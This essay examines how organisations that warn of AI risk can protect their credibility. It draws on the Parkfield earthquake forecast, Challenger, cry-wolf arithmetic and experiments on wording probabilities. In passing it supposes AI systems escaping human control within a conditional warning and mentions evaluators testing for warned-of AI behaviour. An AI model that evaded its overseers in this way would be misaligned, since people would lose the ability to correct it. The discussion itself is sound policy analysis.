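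The *Bulletin* compares the Doomsday Clock to a doctor's diagnosis of the present and says it is not a prediction. A quiet year therefore cannot refute it, and only a catastrophe could do much to confirm it. The hand did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war. The *Bulletin* shows that an institution can keep issuing warnings for 80 years, but its survival is hardly evidence that they were accurate.

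### The earthquake that came late

Parkfield, a hamlet in central California, is a better test because forecasters gave a date for its next earthquake. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) put the chance of another before 1993 at 95 percent. The US Geological Survey and the state of California each spent $1 million to begin installing instruments across the area. They hoped to record the earthquake in detail and to warn the public shortly before it struck.

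In October 1992, a smaller earthquake triggered the highest level of alert, and officials announced a 37 percent chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours. *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California* (Roeloffs and Langbein, 1994) records that this was a false alarm. The longer-term forecast expired at the end of that year.

The national council that advises on earthquake predictions had asked a working group to review the experiment before the deadline passed, and USGS published the findings in *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*. The working group judged the forecasters' model too simple. It let the forecasters set aside the 1934 earthquake, which came only 12 years after the previous one, and so made the timing look more certain than it was. The reviewers also said the forecasters should have allowed for the chance that the model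 was wrong.

But the reviewers still thought Parkfield was the most likely place in the country to record a moderate earthquake as it happened, with a chance of about 10 percent a year. They recommended continuing the experiment long term, with regular outside review. Most of the money had already been spent on installing the instruments, so continuing would cost little. The experiment had also already been useful, since California had used the alert to rehearse its emergency plan, and the experience had made it cheaper to monitor other faults.

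The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, nearly 12 years after the deadline. At 10 percent a year, the chance of waiting that long was about 29 percent, so the delay was consistent with the reviewers' estimate. The instruments recorded the earthquake in great detail but detected no obvious precursors. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) concluded from this, in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, that reliable short-term prediction was not yet possible. The experiment had achieved one of its two aims and given good evidence that the other was unrealistic.

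An organisation that warns about AI could not count on such patience. In the earlier case, as with tornadoes, nobody doubted the danger itself, so the delay discredited only the model. Few people live in the area, so false alarms did little harm, and the money came from governments, which had no shareholders or donors to reassure.

### When protection shelters a mistake

Long grants, endowments and loyal supporters protect an organisation that has misjudged the danger just as well as one that is merely early. For many charities, the only outside check is the possibility that donors will leave. If they remove that check, their staff can go on defending an old opinion for as long as the money lasts, and nobody with a better idea can use that money. The error can even become more persuasive as the organisation ages, because people tend to trust old institutions.

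Parkfield gives this objection some support. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* argues that the forecast was so vague that an earthquake could easily have matched it by chance. According to the same paper, the theory behind the forecast failed comprehensive tests but remained in wide use. Later versions of the theory have more adjustable parts, so they are harder to prove wrong.

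The hedge fund evidence is more reassuring. On average, protected funds recovered after a bad year, whereas they should have kept doing badly if restrictions mainly sheltered bad managers. But clients can judge a fund by its yearly results once the restriction ends, while a charity that warns about AI may have no result to show when its grant ends.

The objection is stronger the better donors can tell sound organisations from mistaken ones in the short run. Suppose a funder supports 100 organisations, of which 30 are sound, and a hostile year would close half of each kind. Protecting them all saves 15 sound organisations and 35 mistaken ones, which is worthwhile if a surviving sound organisation does at least 2.3 times as much good as a surviving mistaken one does harm. If donors had better judgement, the hostile year might instead close 30 percent of the sound organisations and 70 percent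 of the mistaken ones. Protection would then save 9 sound organisations and 49 mistaken ones, and the good done by each sound one would have to be at least 5.4 times the harm done by each mistaken one.

Protection therefore makes most sense where a quiet year is only weak evidence against a warning, and its length should depend on what the organisation has claimed. Consider a donor who starts out undecided about a warning and would stop paying once her confidence in it fell below 20 percent. By the quiet-year formula, she should keep paying for about 14 years if the warning is of a 10 percent risk each year, but for less than two years if it is of a 90 percent chance within three years. If it is of a 10 percent chance within a decade, she would have to wait more than a century, so she needs a test other than elapsed time.

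Outsiders can review the work at dates fixed in advance, so that a bad month in the press can't bring a review forward and a good one can't postpone it. The Parkfield reviewers had sensible questions to answer: whether the earthquake was still likely, whether the reasoning behind the forecast had been wrong, what the work had achieved, and what should change. They worked for the same council that had endorsed the forecast in 1985, which could have made them lenient, but most came from universities and they criticised the forecast plainly. Independent reviewers may be harder to find for AI safety, a small field in which many experts share funders. Including a critic or two on the panel would help.

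A review also needs consequences, and an organisation can agree in advance when it would close. The conditions should concern the danger, not the organisation's popularity. For example, it might agree to close if AI systems had done most of the work in leading laboratories for five years and evaluators had found none of the behaviour it had warned of. Anthropic's promise to pause shows how easily an institution can rewrite such a commitment just before it would have to act on it. It would be safer to write the condition into grant agreements, so that the staff could not waive it alone, and to have any remaining reserves go to another charity.

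A badly chosen condition can do damage. If the Parkfield experiment had been required to close when its forecast failed, the instruments would have been gone by 2004, when the earthquake came. The missed deadline was a good reason to abandon the 95 percent forecast, but the instruments were still worth keeping because an earthquake could come in the following years and waiting for it cost little.

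## When should an institution warn early, and in what words?

The Parkfield reviewers could recommend more waiting because it cost little and few people minded the false alarms. An institution that suspects a danger from AI has a harder choice, since warning too early may weaken its next warning. It can set the choice out as a sum:

value of warning now = expected harm averted now − direct cost − expected damage to later warnings

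Suppose an institution estimates a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm, and thinks a warning has a 20 percent chance of preventing it. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.2, or 10 units. The warning itself does 2 units of harm, including the harm from precautions that other people take.

The institution also expects to give a later warning, about a 20 percent risk of a disaster of the same size. That warning would normally work 20 percent of the time, but only 15 percent of the time if no disaster follows the first warning. The difference is worth 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.05, or 10 units. Since there is a 95 percent chance that the first disaster never happens, the expected loss is 9.5 units. Giving the first warning now gains 10 units but loses 11.5 in total, so the institution should keep quiet. The table shows how easily that answer changes.

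| Assumption | Harm averted now | Direct cost | Damage to later warnings | Value of warning now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 2 | 9.5 | −1.5 |
| Better wording halves the credibility loss | 10 | 2 | 4.75 | +3.25 |
| The institution has an even chance of closing before the later warning | 10 | 2 | 4.75 | +3.25 |
| A false alarm does no damage | 10 | 2 | 0 | +8 |

Warning now is the better choice if the later success rate falls by less than about 4.2 percentage points, rather than the 5 assumed here. Nobody has measured this drop for AI. The hurricane surveys suggest that it could be close to zero, but students in the frost game stopped following advice that was wrong too often.

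By the same arithmetic, a charity with six months' money left has less reason to save its credibility than one with an endowment. But its false alarm may also hurt other organisations. If they bear half of the 9.5 units and the charity ignores that half, it will give a warning that does more harm than good. Fear of blame has the opposite effect and can stop an institution from giving a warning that would do everyone else more good than harm.

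This calculation is simplified. A warning that works also prevents the disaster, so the chance that no disaster follows the warning in the example is 96 percent, not 95. In the other 4 percent of cases, the disaster strikes despite the warning, and the survivors should take the institution more seriously. If its later warning then worked 40 percent of the time, the expected gain would be 1.6 units, which would bring the total back to zero. An institution that warns of extinction can't count on this gain, because there would be no survivors to hear a later warning.

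The essay *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* offers a simpler rule. If a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. This rule leaves out the fact that false alarms lead audiences to discount later warnings, which the essay treats as a bad habit they should unlearn. They may eventually unlearn it, but an institution deciding this month whether to warn has to account for it.

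### A low bar for listening

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends a principle that seems to favour warning. The worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher who was academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors examine many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse.

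Wrongly dismissing a threat to humanity would be about as bad as a mistake can be, so Price concludes that people who dismiss such a threat need a far stronger case than people who only want it taken seriously. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that described talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Some leading AI researchers were worried about that risk, and Price thought the editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure those researchers were wrong.

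His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, a NASA contractor, warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, whereas engineers at the agency put the actual risk at about one in 100. Shuttles had by then flown safely 24 times. If the risk was one in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 percent, so that record was hardly evidence against the engineers' estimate.

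One objection is that anyone could block anything by claiming it has a tiny chance of destroying the world, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price answers that decision-makers must rely on experts to weed out such claims, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

His principle works best when taking a risk seriously means paying for research into it. A long pause in AI development would cost much more and might itself be dangerous, for instance if a reckless rival used the time to take the lead. The low bar for taking a risk seriously would then apply to both dangers, and we could not use the principle to decide which should come first.

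Price is also writing for people who hear warnings, so he doesn't consider how a false alarm affects the warner's next warning. If credibility didn't matter in the example above, it would be worth warning of any danger more than 1 percent likely. The credibility loss raises that threshold to 5.7 percent. Making both disasters a thousand times worse lowers it only to 4.8 percent. The direct cost becomes trivial by comparison, as Price would expect, but the institution is saving its credibility for a later disaster that is now a thousand times worse too. Halving the credibility loss instead lowers the threshold more, to 3.4 percent.

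### Giving a probability

The most direct evidence on wording comes from Study 9 by Caviola and colleagues, in which participants judged someone who had warned of a danger that never arrived. They considered the warner more trustworthy and less to blame if the warning had made clear how likely the danger was. Someone who says that a disaster is improbable but worth preparing for has already told the audience that it probably won't happen.

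The frost game, in which students made repeated decisions, gives some support for including a probability with a warning. When LeClerc and Joslyn gave students the best advice for the costs involved, adding the chance of frost raised trust from 2.42 to 2.83 on the six-point scale and the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20. Both groups saw the same number of false alarms, so the improvement came from the added information. In another version of the game, students given advice without a probability abandoned it after about three nights on average. Explaining the reasoning behind the advice did not raise their trust.

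A probability given alone can lead people to skip a precaution they should take. Students who saw only the chance of frost too often left the roads unsalted when that chance was around 20 percent, just high enough to make salting worthwhile. They may have thought 20 percent was too low to bother with. An institution that gives a small probability should also say what it recommends and why the precaution is worth taking.

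Other experiments test the opposite mistake, in which a forecaster calls something unlikely and then it happens. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 291 people about a volcanologist's forecast of how far lava would flow. Some read that the lava was "unlikely" to reach a certain distance, some that there was a "20% likelihood" it would, and others saw both expressions together. The lava then went that far. The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, but least with the number alone and most with the word alone. Putting the number in brackets after the word preserved significantly less credibility than giving only the number.

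In two further experiments, a range such as 10 to 30 percent protected the forecaster's reputation about as well as a single figure, which is useful to a safety organisation that can't honestly give a precise number. But the wording mainly affected people's opinion of the forecaster, with no clear effect on whether they would evacuate or how much they would pay for insurance.

These results are more useful to someone who has wrongly reassured the public than to someone who has raised a false alarm. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, also tested a "likely" event that did not happen. In that case it made no difference whether the forecaster had used words or numbers.

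When a danger is improbable, giving its probability as a number may even be worse than calling it "unlikely". In two later experiments with 859 people, a financial adviser said either that a share was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had a 20 or 25 percent chance of doing so. When the share failed to rise, people rated the adviser as more credible if he had said "unlikely".

Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews research that helps explain this. A phrase like "it is possible" draws attention to an event happening, while "it is doubtful" draws attention to its not happening. A small percentage can have the same effect as "it is possible". That helps an institution issuing a warning, because people are less likely to prepare for something an expert calls unlikely, but it can also make the warning look mistaken if a year passes without the event.

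The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on food risks, takes a different approach. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* recommends giving probabilities as numbers, but when an event is unlikely, giving the probability that it won't happen. Experts who see a 5 percent chance of something should tell the public they are 95 percent certain it won't happen. This wording would protect an institution from accusations of crying wolf, but few people would recognize it as a warning.

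People may judge a warning by the advice that comes with it rather than by its stated probability. In the experiments with the financial adviser, participants cared mostly about whether his implied advice to buy or not to buy had turned out well. After the researchers controlled for that, the accuracy of his probability had almost no effect on his credibility. If audiences treat AI warnings the same way, they will judge an institution that gives a 5 percent chance of disaster and asks for an expensive pause by how the pause turns out. The institution risks less if it asks for something that would be useful even without a disaster, such as better security at AI laboratories.

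Small probabilities are also easy to abuse. One commenter on an online forum suggested that someone issuing a warning could choose a probability high enough to make people act but too low for anyone to blame him if nothing happened. Scoring many of his predictions would expose this, but a safety organisation rarely makes enough predictions for that to work.

### Evidence and company

In Study 7, Caviola and colleagues found that people were more willing to warn of a danger if there was objective evidence for it. An astronomer who warns of an asteroid that everyone can see risks little blame if it misses, because nobody can say she imagined it. Someone who predicts how machines that don't exist yet will behave is asking people to trust her judgment, and is easier to blame if she is wrong.

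For AI, the closest thing to visible proof of danger is a well-documented incident or a test that outsiders can repeat. Even such evidence may not settle much, as the dispute over the break-in at Hugging Face showed. An institution that warned only of what it could demonstrate would protect its reputation, but it would give no warning of dangers that leave no evidence until late.

Study 5 found that people were much more likely to warn of an unlikely disaster if others had already done so, because they would not be blamed alone. Study 6, a simulation, showed how this can start a cascade when experts disagree about how likely the danger is. The most worried expert speaks first, which makes it safer for the next most worried to speak, and so on.

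A cascade can depend on one person. Suppose one of five experts will speak alone, a second will speak if one person already has, a third if two have, and so on. All five will speak. But if the first decides to wait for one other person, nobody speaks, although the group is almost as worried as before. This resembles the synchronisation risk that keeps informed traders from acting alone.

An open letter solves the problem by letting everyone speak at once, especially if the organisers publish it only after enough people have signed. But signatories who disagree about probabilities and dates usually have to leave them out, as in the 2023 statement on extinction. A joint warning therefore tends to omit the kind of number that Study 9 found helpful. Organisers could print each signatory's own estimate beside their name, which would also show readers how far the experts disagree.

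A hundred signatures on a warning amount to fewer than a hundred separate pieces of evidence, since some people sign because others have. Studies 5 and 7 measured how willing people were to warn, so they can't show whether audiences more readily forgive a false alarm that came from a group or was well documented.

Caviola and colleagues also recommend systems that publish experts' estimates and arguments anonymously. Anonymity would remove the fear of personal blame, but it would also hide each expert's track record. The organisers could keep the names private and publish each expert's score under a code.

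They also suggest asking experts on a regular schedule what could go wrong, so that an expert who mentions an unlikely danger is only answering a question. A safety organisation could similarly publish a risk estimate every January, whether or not it had anything alarming to report.

### Conditions instead of dates

A warning can name a condition instead of a date. An institution might say, "Once AI systems can do most of the research in a leading laboratory without help, we see a 30 percent chance that people lose control of one within two years." Quiet years before AI reaches that level would not count against this warning. If AI reached that level and two years passed without such a loss of control, a listener who had been 50 percent confident in the institution should now be about 41 percent confident.

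A warning has to state its condition in words that let other people check it. It should say who will judge whether AI has reached the threshold and what should happen when it does. A condition that nobody can observe is no better than a missing date. A commenter on *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* observed that people learn to ignore anyone who only makes predictions that nobody can refute.

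Conditions can also make agreement easier, because ministers can agree on a rule without settling when it will apply. One who thinks the threshold is thirty years away gives up little by promising to require outside tests when AI reaches it, and one who expects it next year gets the rule in time.

Anthropic's promise to pause was conditional in this way, and the company said ambiguous tests were one reason it dropped the promise. A government rule would be harder for one company to withdraw, but its tests could be just as ambiguous.

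A conditional warning can also prompt action too late. If the dangerous period is short, politicians who wait for the threshold may have no time to draft a law, train inspectors or negotiate with other countries. The institution therefore has to ask for some preparation beforehand, which will look premature to anyone who thinks the threshold is far away.

### A range of dates

Policymakers will still ask when the danger might come. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that the honest answer is a very wide range. He considers "transformative" AI, roughly AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

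Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people disagree, and nobody has good grounds for assuming that their own side is more likely to be right. Many of those people are also very uncertain. When Ord wrote, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, considered 2028 the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. But he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by then, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

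Reducing a forecast like that to one year misleads almost everyone. Forecasters may mean the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, but Ord thinks most people take it as the date after which they can complain that it hasn't. He expects critics to treat *AI 2027* this way when 2027 comes, and to criticize even people who never endorsed it. He therefore advises those who worry about AI to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if advanced AI takes a long time to arrive.

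Ord also expects ministers to misuse a wide range of dates by choosing whichever one suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that possible. An institution can make this harder by attaching probabilities to dates within the range. Ord himself gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. A government can plan for that, and the forecast would not be discredited if those five years passed without transformative AI.

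But a very wide range is almost impossible to refute. Events might not clearly contradict Ord's interval for a century. Probabilities for particular dates also help with this, because other forecasters will give different ones, and listeners can see over the years whose fit events better.

Ord's view also affects what an institution should work on. He thinks a book takes about five years to have its full effect, and he estimates an 80 percent chance that it will do so in time. He would like people who worry about AI to put more effort into slow projects like this, and governments to prepare more for AI arriving early. An institution that did both would be less exposed if AI arrived earlier or later than expected.

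### The case for speaking bluntly

Many campaigners think careful wording of this kind would be a disaster. In a forum debate about crying wolf, one argued that governments rarely act urgently on hedged statements. He thought overconfidence would damage the movement's credibility mainly among technical experts, while the people who now mattered were voters and officials. He also doubted that humanity could survive a dangerous superintelligence without someone being accused of crying wolf at some point. If he is right, an institution that refuses to risk that embarrassment cannot give a useful warning.

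This objection is serious because wording can reduce the benefit of a warning as well as the credibility loss. If hedged language halves both the credibility loss in the example and the chance that the warning works, from 20 percent to 10, the value of warning falls to −1.75, slightly worse than the blunt version. Hedging is worthwhile only if the warning still works more than 13.5 percent of the time. None of the experiments on wording measured whether a careful warning changes government policy.

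The argument is even stronger for someone who thinks disaster is likely. At a 70 percent chance, the blunt warning in the example averts 140 units of expected harm and does only 3 units of expected damage to later warnings, so hedging would be a mistake if it made the warning even slightly less effective. Much of the dispute about tone therefore comes from disagreement about probability. MIRI's bluntness is consistent with its beliefs, and an organisation that puts the risk at 5 percent can consistently object to it.

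Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described a similar conflict over policy. He had supported measures that would be useful whenever powerful AI arrived, such as independent testing and better security at laboratories. He came to worry that it might arrive by 2027, and thought these measures would "almost certainly not" be enough if it did. Dramatising a specific danger might persuade politicians to do more, but he feared that if the danger did not appear, they would pay less attention to later ones.

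It is less clear that blunt language moves politics. Even the American voters who expected AI to cause extinction rarely named it as a main issue, and much of the reach of Coxon's post may have come from its timing.

Headlines about the September 2026 warnings included Hubinger's number but left out his caveat about today's models, and retellings of Coxon's warning kept his date but dropped his "could". An institution that wants the public to hear its uncertainty should therefore state it in the sentence that journalists will quote, preferably as a short number.

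An institution can also be unsure of the danger but sure of what to do about it. A hotel manager who smells smoke may think there is probably no fire and still tell everybody to leave at once. The guests need only a clear instruction and a reason for it, so she doesn't have to exaggerate the chance of a fire. A safety organisation can likewise say, "This probably won't happen, but governments should require these tests now." That is harder when the remedy is expensive, because the people who would pay for it want to know how likely the danger is.

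Institutions can also be too cautious about issuing warnings. *Grand (meta) challenges in planetary health* cites the climate scientist James Hansen's view that "scientific reticence" delayed public recognition of the risks of climate change. A warning may also work better before people get used to a danger. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, warnings can be less effective for people who have already taken a risk safely, and an early warning may lose its effect if many safe experiences follow it. If an institution waits, its audience may already have used AI happily for years, but if it warns early, it will probably have to repeat the warning.

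Forethought also argues against waiting for certainty on the grounds that the uncertainty will probably last until the events are under way, when only crude responses remain. Suppose a warning now has a 20 percent chance of working, while one backed by conclusive evidence would have a 60 percent chance. Leaving other consequences aside, waiting is better only if the evidence has more than a one-in-three chance of arriving in time for people to act on it. A flood forecaster can estimate that chance because she knows roughly how long water takes to travel downstream from the gauge. Nobody knows how long governments would have between conclusive evidence of a dangerous AI system and the harm it could do.
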